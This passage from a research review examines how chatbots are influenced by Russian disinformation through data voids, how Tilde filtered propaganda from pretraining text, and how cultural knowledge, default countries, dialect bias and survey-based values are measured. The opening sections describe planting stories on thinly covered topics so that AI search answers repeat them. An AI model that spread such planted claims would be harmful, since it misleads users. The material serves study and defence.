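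Almost all of the 34 references to Pravda sites came from Microsoft's Copilot. Fourteen appeared in replies to NewsGuard's narrow questions, and the other 20 in replies to questions the researchers had written to match very specific Pravda stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite these sites because of "data voids", subjects on which good sources are scarce. They reason that if the network had influenced the models more widely, its sites would also appear in answers to broader questions.

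The data-void explanation fits the results, but it does not rule out manipulation. Anyone trying to influence chatbots would do best to invent stories that no one else covers, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a data void can be artificial. An article in Riddle, a publication on Russian affairs, argues that the study's findings are compatible with NewsGuard's. Even an answer that rejects a false claim can lend some credibility to the site it cites. Of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without using it to support a false claim, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented it as one of several conflicting sources.

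Several groups repeated this kind of test in 2026, with very different results. The largest study, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), found little propaganda. Greene and Shapiro put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. They generated some of the questions from Kremlin propaganda and others from ordinary news about Ukraine. Fewer than 10% of answers to the propaganda questions agreed with the Kremlin's narratives, and the rate was lower for the ordinary questions. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news far more often. The best model depended on the measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's account of events, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

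Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia in a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, an organisation that studies online disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids, deliberately choosing claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not, so other outlets had no capture to report. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Defence Ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence of Russian control to stating the capture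 as fact.

Both models repeated the claims in about 70% of their 128 answers, but this figure includes answers like Claude's on Volnoye. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%. These rates are still well above Greene and Shapiro's, which is unsurprising because GDI chose subjects on which a search would find mostly the Russian version. A user is unlikely to get an answer that presents the Russian claim as true when asking how the war began, but might when checking a rumour about one village.

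The results of a study by the British think tank Demos fall between these. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian group under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them. The foundation is not part of the Pravda network, so planted stories can also come from elsewhere, in this case from a body that looks like a human-rights group.

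Most of this evidence concerns chatbots that can search the web, so it does not show how much Pravda text is in training corpora or what models learned from it. To measure that, researchers would have to search a corpus for the network's pages and then test the model with web search turned off.

### Removing the text

A developer with a list of suspect sites can exclude them. GDI tried this by blocking 191 sites from Claude's web search. The number of answers whose search results included a blocked site fell from 30 out of 34 to one. But blocking made no clear difference to how often Claude agreed with the claims being tested (10 out of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is too small to show whether the list helps. One reason it might not is that a blocked site's story can reach the model through another site that has copied it.

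Bergmanis and colleagues at Tilde removed text before pretraining and believe they were the first to filter training text in this way. They started by blocking lists of web addresses in all languages. The lists covered outlets under EU sanctions, the Pravda network and sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator. The researchers describe complying with the sanctions as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice.

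The remaining Russian text still contained what they considered strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so they added a topic filter for Russian only. A program sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters based on which words tend to occur together, and they deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

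Their main reason is that Russian law distorts what people can publish on these subjects. Since March 2022, public opposition to the war in Ukraine has carried a prison sentence of up to 15 years, and a December 2022 law tightened restrictions on positive statements about LGBT people. Bergmanis and colleagues argue that Russian web text on these topics therefore reflects the suppression of other views rather than a real consensus, and that a model trained on it would learn a one-sided account. They also cite the Russian state's large-scale manipulation of the web.

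The objection is that this filter builds a political judgement into the model. It deletes text by subject, whatever position the writer takes. A Russian journalist in exile who writes against the war uses many of the same keywords as a state broadcaster, and so does a gay man in Riga who describes his life in Russian on a forum. If their pages fall into a deleted cluster, the filter removes some of the views that Russian law suppresses. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove social and cultural nuance, particularly from forums.

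Keeping all the text would not be neutral either, since the model would learn from whatever the Russian authorities had allowed to remain online. A more selective filter could judge each document by its position instead of its topic, but somebody would still have to decide which positions to remove.

Limiting the topic filter to Russian is also debatable. Bergmanis and colleagues say that the other languages in their corpus come from media environments where people can express a range of views. Yet in the WorldStateMedia audit, controlled outlets supply 99.8% of the Hungarian state-media pages and 91.4% of the Turkish ones, and state media makes up over 3% of all text in both languages, compared with 1% in Russian. These figures are a reason to check Hungarian and Turkish too, although both countries also have private media and their web text may not be as one-sided as Russia's on the war.

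Removing documents is a greater loss in a language with little text. Tilde could delete 5% of its Russian documents and still have 77.5 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). A developer who removed all state media from the Uyghur text in FineWeb-2 would lose more than a sixth of the pages, including ordinary reports on weather, sport and farming from which a model could learn the language.

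Nobody has measured whether Tilde's filter changed the model's answers. Bergmanis and colleagues did not test for political bias or train a second model without the filter for comparison. They cite the cost of training and the lack of suitable bias tests for most of the model's languages, and they warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. A cheaper experiment would be to train two small models, one with the deleted 5% and one without it, and ask both in Russian, Ukrainian and Latvian about the war.

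## Testing cultural knowledge, default countries and treatment of dialects

To find out what a model has learned from its training corpus, researchers have to question the model itself.

### Everyday knowledge

BLEnD, a 2024 test, covers everyday life, including food, sport, family, school, work and holidays. One of its questions is "What is the most common snack for school children in the U.S.?" *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes an extended version with 33 language-region pairs, such as Tamil in Sri Lanka and Tamil in Singapore. For each new pair, at least five local people answered the questions from their own experience, without a search engine or language model.

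BLEnD has two formats. In one, the model writes a short answer, and a program checks whether it matches an answer local people gave. In the other, the model chooses among four answers from different countries, and the correct one is the most common answer among people in the region.

Scores depend heavily on the question format. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 85% on the multiple-choice questions about Morocco, which are in English. When it had to write its own answers, it scored 43% in English and 31% in Arabic. With four options, a model only has to recognise which dish sounds Moroccan. Chatbot users don't supply options, so the short-answer scores are probably closer to what a Moroccan user would experience.

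The short answers also help separate knowledge of a place from skill in a language. In Tamil, GPT-4.1 scored 65% on Singapore but 39% on Sri Lanka, which suggests that its knowledge of Sri Lanka is weaker. On Ireland, it scored 60% in English and 41% in Irish, so it failed in Irish on some questions that it could answer in English. On France, it did better in the local language, scoring 79% in French and 67% in English.

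Part of such a gap can come from the scoring. Human checkers rated one team's system 18 percentage points higher on its Persian answers than the scoring program did, because the program missed some of the many forms a Persian word can take. Ousidhoum and colleagues chose strict matching anyway. They point out that a croissant and a piece of cake are similar in meaning, but people in a region may eat only one of them for breakfast.

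*MSQA* (2026) has scores for more recent models, on questions written in each language rather than translated. GPT-5.5 scored 55.6 out of 100 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.8. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French but 16.9 in Thai and 11.3 in Chinese. *MSQA* attributes such differences mainly to how much text about each culture the models saw in training. That can't easily explain the low Thai and Chinese scores, because the previous version, Opus 4.6, scored 51.0 in Thai and 43.9 in Chinese. A model that had become less willing to guess would also score badly, even if it knew as much as before.

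Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. In *CultureForest* (2026), a test of reasoning about cultural norms, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 91% and 97% on the easy questions and between 51% and 58% on the hard ones. For CulturalBench, a multiple-choice test covering 45 regions and 17 topics, people worked with AI to find questions that models get wrong. According to *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026), models do far worse than people on this test, especially on under-represented regions. Because the questions were meant to make models fail, the scores are a poor guide to how often a model errs on an ordinary question.

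### Judging what is acceptable

NormAd tests knowledge of etiquette with 2,615 short stories set in 75 countries. The model has to answer "yes", "no" or "neither" to whether a character's action is acceptable. A story might describe a guest who walks into a host's living room in outdoor shoes. Along with the story, the prompt includes a specific rule (guests take off their shoes at the door), a country and a general value (respect for the host's home), or only the name of a country. The model has to rely more on its own knowledge when the prompt contains less information.

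Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, ran the test on seven models. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.8% with the rule in the prompt and 65.3% with only the country. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 89.5% and 55.9%. Much of the drop comes from the way the test works rather than from a lack of cultural knowledge.

The correct answer is "neither" for 30.5% of the stories. NormAd creates these by pairing a story with a rule from another group of cultures, so that the rule has no bearing on the action. A model given only a country's name doesn't have the rule, so it cannot determine that the rule doesn't apply. Gemini got none of these stories right when given only the country. It scored 65.3% overall in that setting, so it got about 94% of the other stories right. Singh and colleagues recommend asking separately whether a rule applies and whether the action follows it.

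### Translated questions

Researchers often extend a test to new languages with machine translation, according to *CultureMINE*. This is much cheaper than writing new questions, but the translated questions keep the assumptions of the country where they were written. For the Australian version of BLEnD, the team replaced "the U.S." with "Australia" in the question about school snacks. That works because Australian children also eat snacks at school. In a country where children go home for lunch and eat nothing at school, the question would have no natural answer.

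BLEnD's organisers partly allow for this. They translated the original questions for most of the new languages, but local people could mark a question as not applying to their culture, as a Bulgarian might with one about the Mid-Autumn Festival. This identifies questions that don't fit Bulgaria but doesn't add those a Bulgarian would have thought of, such as when people take off the red and white threads they wear in March.

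The problem is greater with tests of school and university subjects. Global MMLU takes a well-known English test of this kind, labels the questions that depend on cultural knowledge and offers the test in 42 languages. Without the labels, a developer might treat a high score on Swahili questions about the US constitution as evidence that the model suits users in Tanzania.

### Which country a model assumes

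Questions in knowledge tests name the country they are about. To find out which country a model's answers describe when the question names none, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues built CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions). It has 1,320 questions, 20 on each of 66 subjects, including "What traditional dances exist?" and "What is the role of neighbors?" The researchers drafted the questions with GPT-5.1, removed repetitions and accidental mentions of places, and machine-translated them, with corrections, into 23 other languages, including Chinese, Assamese and Basque.

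Each prompt left the place open, as in "What values shape family life in region/place?", and told the model to choose one and answer briefly. The researchers asked eight models every question in all 24 languages. A model judge then listed up to five places that each answer mentioned or implied. The judge was right in 98% of the 264 cases used to check it.

The table shows how often each model chose a country where the language of the question is official. The counts for Japan exclude answers to questions in Japanese, and the counts for the United States exclude answers to questions in English.

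| Model | Chose a country where the language is official | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the United States | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 811 | 944 | 0.40 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-Next | 71% | 1,861 | 483 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 | 0.48 |
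| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0.50 |
| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 | 0.59 |

In most of their answers, all the models except Command R chose a country that matched the language. Among countries that didn't match, Japan was the most common choice for five models and the United States for two, and the two countries tied for Gemini.

Japan's lead over the United States is partly a result of how mentions were counted. English questions cannot add to the American total, but they account for 2,893 of Japan's 13,261 mentions. Without the English and Japanese questions, Japan has 10,368 mentions and the United States 8,782, and each country comes out ahead in 11 of the remaining 22 languages. The paper's title, which describes all models as obsessed with Japan, is therefore too strong. Japan's share is still surprising, since China has more than ten times as many people but got only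 3,908 mentions.

The results also varied by topic. The United States led on geography and the economy, and Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history. South Korea, which rarely appeared elsewhere, came third on media and entertainment. This is only a guess, but a model may default to the country with the most famous examples of the topic, which would explain South Korea's place in entertainment. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared models at different stages of training and suspect that post-training is the cause.

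In languages with little text online, the models mostly chose a country that matched the language. They did so for 83% of the Assamese questions but only 31% of the English ones. Answers in English covered 157 countries and regions, compared with 38 in Amharic. Someone who asks in Amharic probably lives in Ethiopia or has family there, so an Ethiopian answer may be right. A match is weaker evidence of a suitable answer in Spanish, because an answer about Spain counts as a match even if the user lives in Peru.

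Normalized entropy, the last column of the table, measures how evenly a model spreads its answers over countries. If pᵢ is the share of answers about country i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Dividing this by log n, the largest value it can have with n countries, gives a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model must choose among four countries. Its normalized entropy is 1 if it picks each country 25% of the time, and 0 if it always picks Japan. If it picks Japan 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the score is 0.68. The score would be the same if another of the four countries got the 70%, so it doesn't show which country the model picks most often. A score of 1 also isn't obviously the right target, because an even spread would give Malta as many answers as India.

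CROQ may not reflect ordinary use well, because people rarely tell a chatbot to choose a country. Someone in Nairobi who asks what to serve at a wedding means a wedding in Nairobi, and a chatbot could ask where the user lives, give a general answer or use the location that the app provides. CROQ's instruction to choose a country rules out asking the user or answering generally, although Command R still gave no identifiable place in 15% of its answers. The instruction may also encourage the model to choose an interesting example. CROQ is therefore better evidence of which countries a model names most readily than of how often real users get answers for the wrong country.

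The eight models date from 2024 and 2025, and several are small, cheap versions, though the researchers call them all "frontier" models. Newer models may have different defaults.

A second test has the model choose from fixed options. *DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) rewrites BLEnD questions so that they no longer name a country. One is "What do people usually have for breakfast?" The answer key assigns each of the four options to a different place: eggs to the United States, porridge to West Java, soy milk to China and toast to the United Kingdom. The benchmark has 304 such questions covering 12 countries and regions.

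Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, chose British answers 18% of the time and American ones 17%, after an adjustment for how often each country appeared among the options. An even split among the 12 countries and regions would be 8% each. Ethiopia and northern Nigeria got 3% each. These results do not contradict CROQ, because Japan was not included and all the questions were in English. However, the answers are only weakly tied to countries. Many British people eat porridge, and a model may pick toast without associating it with any particular country.

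### Judging people by their dialect

To test how a model treats dialect speakers, researchers give it the same content in standard and regional language and ask it to judge the writers. Because this matched design keeps the content constant, content cannot explain any difference in the judgements.

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) took 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. GPT-4o translated each text into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. The researchers then showed a model both versions as the work of Writer A and Writer B. In a separate condition, they told the model which writer used a dialect without showing it the texts.

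In the first task, the model assigned ten adjectives to the two writers, for example five like "illiterate" and five like "scholarly". The bias score is the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype, plus the share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite, minus 1. If each writer gets five adjectives, and four of the dialect writer's are like "illiterate" and four of the standard writer's are like "scholarly", the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 1 means the adjectives fit the stereotype completely, 0 means they show no pattern, and −1 means they completely reverse it.

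In the second task, the model made decisions about the writers. In one item, both writers are looking for work at a career fair, and the model has to send one to a stall hiring psychiatrists and the other to a stall hiring farmworkers. If it follows the stereotype in 75 of 100 decisions, the score is 0.5.

All ten models showed bias in both tasks. Given only the texts, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for education in the adjective task and 0.91 in the decision task, meaning it nearly always gave the dialect writer the job requiring less education. Telling a model outright that a writer used a dialect usually made the bias stronger. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family.

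Surveys find that Germans think of dialect speakers as friendly. The models matched this view in the decision task, but in the adjective task they more often described dialect speakers as unfriendly.

Mistaking dialect for bad spelling does not fully explain the models' bias against it. To test that explanation, Bui and colleagues altered about half the words in the standard texts by adding typos or by deleting, inserting or replacing words. The altered texts produced less bias than the dialect texts on every trait except friendliness.

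However, even a slight preference would score 1 if it always went the same way, because the model had to send one writer to each stall. The effect might be smaller for an employer who asks a model to assess one application at a time. The texts are also unusual, since Germans mostly speak their dialects and rarely write encyclopedia articles in them.

Other research looks at how chatbots reply to dialect speakers. Burke (2025), in *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers*, describes a University of California, Berkeley, study that compared ChatGPT's replies to different varieties of English. Replies to varieties from places such as India, Ireland and Nigeria were 18% worse on stereotyping, 25% worse on demeaning content and 15% worse on condescension than replies to American or British English. Burke also reports that an English council's AI assistant struggled to understand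 a radio presenter who used the Derbyshire words "mardy" and "duck".

A model can also remove a dialect from someone's writing. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, had five small open models rewrite emails, social media posts and news articles, including texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. They counted how many of 108 regional expressions and constructions remained. In one example, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" became "Please complete the task & respond promptly."

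When the prompt asked for more professional and grammatical text, the models removed 53% of the regional features. They removed 72% of those that express politeness or social standing, such as "Respected sir", and 37% of regional vocabulary. The paper's headline figure is only 10%, probably because that average includes texts that had no regional features to remove.

Some of these changes are what the user asked for. A person who wants an email to sound more professional may be glad to lose "discuss about", while another may not notice that the greeting has become less respectful. Navneet and colleagues did not ask speakers of these varieties which changes they would accept. A rewrite can also keep regional features but change the meaning. Qwen3-8B removed the fewest features, but its rewrites were the furthest in meaning from the originals.

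### Order effects and leaked questions

The order in which a prompt presents information can change a model's choice. Arora and colleagues measured this by adding a fact about each option to their questions (for example, that soy milk is a traditional drink in China) and then changing only the order of the facts. If order made no difference, a model would choose the option whose fact came first 25% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28% of the time and GPT-5.4 Nano 42%.

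Researchers can balance out the effect of order by running every question in several orders and averaging the results, as Arora and colleagues did. But an average can hide how weak a preference is. A model that picks toast when the British fact comes first and soy milk when the Chinese fact comes first has no firm default to measure. GPT-5.4 Nano chose the same country in all four orders for only 36% of the questions, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

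Published questions can also leak into training data, and a model may then answer them from memory. BLEnD's original questions have been public since 2024. In the 2026 competition that Ousidhoum and colleagues organised, one team's system combining GPT-5.2 with retrieval scored between 94% and 100% on the old short-answer questions but averaged 59.5% on the new ones.

On the old questions about Ethiopia in Amharic, the team's system scored 97.8% and GPT-4.1 scored 35.4%, so the old questions were not simply easier. Ousidhoum and colleagues think it plausible that developers had trained recent models on the public questions. The documents that the system searched may also have contained the answers, in which case GPT-5.2 would not have needed to memorise them. Repeating the test without retrieval would help to separate the two explanations.

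## Comparing a model's stated values with survey answers

Questions about values have no answer key, so researchers compare a model's answers with people's survey answers. One question in the World Values Survey is "How important is God in your life?" People answer on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important). In the survey's seventh wave, which reached 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1 and 39% of Americans chose 10.

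Researchers give the model the same question and answer scale that survey respondents were given. Some don't describe a respondent in the prompt, to find the model's default answer. Others describe one, such as a person born and living in Thailand, to test whether the model can reproduce Thai opinion. They either ask the question many times or read the probability that the model assigns to each option. Then they calculate how far the model's answers are from each country's.

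### The first large comparisons

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international surveys. The researchers put the questions to a model from Anthropic, where they worked. By default, its answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking in Russian made little difference, and the answers stayed closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion.

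Asking the model how a Russian would answer moved its answers towards Russian opinion overall, but sometimes too far. About 31% of Russians, and a similar share of Americans, called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer less than 1% of the time by default and 74% of the time when asked to answer as a Russian. It almost never gave "morally acceptable" as a Russian's answer, although 42% of Russians did.

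*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compares five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with 107 countries and territories. It uses ten survey questions, on subjects such as religion, trust and abortion, that political scientists use to place countries on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to self-expression, which includes tolerance and gender equality.

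All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland on this map and 4.10 from Jordan. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in a given country, its average distance from the countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The instruction reduced its distance from Jordan to 0.36 but increased its distance from Finland to 2.43.

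The map's two axes account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so a model can appear next to Finland on the map and still answer a particular question differently from most Finns.

### What a distance can hide

Durmus and colleagues used a measure that ignores the order of the options, so if everyone in a country answers "agree", a model that always answers "strongly agree" gets the same score as one that always answers "strongly disagree". Many later studies use the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for order. This distance is the least movement needed to turn one set of answers into the other, counting both how many answers move and how far.

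On a four-point scale, let F(k) be the share of the model's answers that are k or lower, and G(k) the same share for the population. The distance is then

|F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + |F(3) − G(3)|.

Suppose a model always answers 2. In one country, 80% of people answer 2 and 20% answer 3. To match the model, the 20% would have to move one step, so the distance is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. In another country, half the people answer 1 and half answer 4. The first half would have to move one step and the second half two steps, so the distance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5.

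The model looks much closer to the country where people mostly agree, even though it has no information about that country. It could get closer to the divided country only by varying its answers, because always answering 1, 3 or 4 also gives a distance of 1.5.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave similar answers for different countries, near the middle of almost every scale. A country whose people also answer near the middle will then seem well represented. The paper therefore also takes into account how much a model's answers for a country differ from the global average.

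### Gemma, Bielik and Qwen

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tested whether models match the values of the country where they were made. They used Google's Gemma3-12B from the United States, Bielik-11B from Poland and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B from China. They defined 63 personas by country, sex, age group and education, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. Each model answered the question about God 100 times for each persona.

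The researchers compared the answers with those of real people who fitted each description. The survey's seventh wave did not include Poland, so they used Slovakia instead. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance, divided by 9 so that 1 is the largest possible distance on the ten-point scale.

| Model | American personas | Chinese personas | Slovak personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B (United States) | 0.293 | 0.199 | 0.306 |
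| Bielik-11B (Poland) | 0.288 | 0.173 | 0.249 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.348 | 0.436 | 0.286 |

No model was closest to its country of origin. Bielik and Gemma were both closest to China, and Qwen was further from China than any other model was from any country.

Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute Bielik's and Gemma's low distances from the Chinese answers largely to how the survey answers are distributed. Chinese answers cluster at 1, while American answers have a large peak at 10 and a smaller one at 1. A model that always answered 1 would be only 0.20 from China as a whole, about the same as Gemma. Models rarely spread their answers enough to match the Americans. For the American man described above, Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the time, although 37% of the real men chose 10.

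Shape cannot fully explain the results, because a model still has to put its answers at the correct end of the scale. Bielik mostly answered 1 or 2 for the Chinese personas and between 5 and 8 for the others, so it had learned that Chinese people tend to be less religious. Gemma must have adjusted its answers by country too. The paper describes it as answering 7 for nearly every persona in all three countries, but a model that did so would be about 0.47 from China's survey answers.

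Qwen's answers, by contrast, were 7 or 8 even for most Chinese personas. The researchers suspect that raters preferred moderately religious answers during post-training because they seemed safer, but they did not test Qwen's base model. Qwen also has about a third as many parameters as the other two models, so its size may be part of the reason.

The study also tried to correct two of the models with further training, but it is based on a single question. A model's origin may matter more for other values. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Western models favour autonomy while Chinese models favour harmony.

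### An audit of advice

Few people ask a chatbot survey questions such as how important God is, but many ask for advice about their families. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested such advice, partly because a model may recognise a values questionnaire and answer it differently from an ordinary request. In one of the audit's ten dilemmas, a woman who married six months ago wants to keep her career, but her husband and both families expect her to give it up.

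Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the dilemmas for users from ten countries. For most countries, the prompt came in three versions: the local language alone, the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and English with that sentence. The United States was the baseline, with a prompt in English that named no country.

Two model judges scored each of the 840 answers from 1 for strongly collectivist to 5 for strongly individualist. Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for the user's country based on the World Values Survey. A positive result means the advice was more individualist than the country's survey-based score.

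The average gap was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. The audit compared the models using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. It was 0.02 (negligible) between Claude and GPT-5.4 and about 0.32 (fairly small) between Claude and Gemini. Nigeria had the largest gap of any country, at +1.85. Only Japan had a negative gap, of −0.43, which the audit attributes to an outdated stereotype of Japan as group-minded.

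These gaps depend on the survey scores, which have a serious problem. The audit's labels for four survey items don't match those in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), a catalogue of the survey's data. The audit labels Q71 as attitudes to authority, but the catalogue lists it as confidence in the government. Q45, labelled as divorce, is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, and the divorce item is Q185. Q31, labelled as obedience, is about whether men make better business executives than women. Q75, labelled as gender roles, is about confidence in universities.

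The country scores suggest that this is more than a labelling error. China scores 1.00 on Q71 and Mexico scores 5.00. That makes no sense as a measure of deference to parents or managers, but it could reflect high trust in the government in China and low trust in Mexico. As the audit describes its scale, these scores would also mean that every Chinese respondent chose one end and every Mexican respondent chose the other. The audit probably stretched the differences between countries, which would make the size of any gap hard to interpret.

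The result for Japan is no more reliable. When Jeripity Venkata repeated the calculation without the three dilemmas on marriage and gender, the gap widened to −0.48, but five of the seven remaining dilemmas also rely on Q71 or Q31. The gaps are weak evidence about any country until someone recalculates them with suitable survey items.

The judges' scores for the advice do not depend on the survey. On their scale, 3 is balanced and higher scores are more individualist. The scores averaged 4.23 for the American baseline and between 3.71 and 3.94 for the other versions of the prompt, so the models leaned individualist but adjusted somewhat to the user. When the user named a country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, by about 0.14 points each. The switch had no clear effect on GPT-5.4's advice.

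Even this lean may have another explanation. In most of the dilemmas, the user already wants the individualist option. One user hates the degree their parents chose, and another feels no connection to the person their family wants them to marry. A model that tends to support whatever the user wants would score as individualist. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add dilemmas in which the user wants to stay near their parents while their friends urge them to leave.

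### The reliability objection

If a model's stated values change with the layout of a question, comparing them with survey answers may measure the effect of the layout. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this with 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of layout could therefore matter more than a typical difference between countries.

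The researchers also had the models choose between cover letters written to express different values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models' preferences changed with the number of points on the rating scale and with whether the model had to explain its reasoning first. For some values, they also depended on whether the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

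Earlier research claimed that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues got a similar result when the model had to favour one country's people over another's. But when they added "no preference" as an option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

A user would probably get the neutral answer in an ordinary conversation. But the forced preferences could still cause harm, because some real tasks leave no neutral option. For example, a model ranking aid projects must put one country's project above another's.

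Khan and colleagues also told models to answer as people from particular countries. Averaged over all comparisons, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from human answers as the countries were from each other. With a prompt optimised on real survey answers, the ratio was 1.9. Part of this gap may come from comparing single answers with national averages. If half a country answers 1 and half answers 4, its average is 2.5, and a model answering as any one of those people would be 1.5 points away from it.

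Even stable survey answers might be a poor guide to how a model behaves. People's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with some of what they do, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of models. A model could rate God's importance at 5 and still give sensible advice to a devout user who has to choose between a religious festival and a conference. To check, researchers would have to compare a model's survey answers with its advice on the same subjects, in several countries.

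### What defenders of the method reply

Researchers who use surveys reply that they can average out much of the noise. Tao and colleagues asked every question in ten wordings, except with GPT-3, and found that no single wording had a systematic effect. But they only changed the description of the respondent, for instance from "average human being" to "typical person". They did not reverse the options or change the scale, the changes that caused problems in Khan and colleagues' study.

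A stronger reply is that the broad pattern recurs with different models and questions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, tested seven models against 64 countries, according to a summary by Czolgowski and Iyasele. The models matched the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland best, and Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh worst. Changes in layout would be unlikely to produce such similar results each time. But they could easily change whether a model comes out closer to Finland or to the Netherlands, so small differences in a ranking mean little.

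Khan and colleagues do not reject survey comparisons altogether either. They recommend that researchers settle on their methods before seeing the results and have others try to overturn the findings with small changes to the test.

Another way to reduce the noise is to ask the model what percentage of Nigerians, for example, would choose each option, instead of having it answer 100 times as a Nigerian. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite research by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which such estimates were closer to the real figures than repeated answers were.

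Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, found that models can be good at a similar task, estimating what share of American women would find a given online comment toxic. One estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. The researchers expect models to do worse for small or specific groups, about which there is less training text. Even a model that estimates Nigerian opinion accurately may give a Nigerian advice that doesn't reflect it.

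### Whether to match a national average

Even a perfectly reliable comparison would not settle what a developer should aim for. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging within a country hides large differences of opinion. In the American survey data, 31% of respondents had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the government, 38% had not very much and 31% had none at all. The average is close to "not very much", which most respondents did not choose.

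Matching the whole spread of answers avoids this problem, and it makes sense if a company wants a model to predict survey results. It makes less sense for a chatbot. To match American answers on the importance of God, a chatbot would have to act devout in some conversations and indifferent in others, regardless of who was asking.

More detailed personas help only a little. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite research by Hu and Collier in which traits such as age, sex and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements on most tasks. Two women of the same age and education in Bratislava can disagree about religion, and a model given only those facts cannot distinguish between them.

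Matching a country's survey answers can also mean favouring the majority's view over that of the person asking. Tao and colleagues' ten questions include whether homosexuality is justifiable. If most people in a country say it is not, a model can reduce its "cultural bias" towards that country, on their measure, by giving the same answer. A gay man there who asks how to talk to his parents would get better help from a model that predicted their likely reaction, and did not answer as if he agreed with them, than from one that expressed the majority's disapproval.

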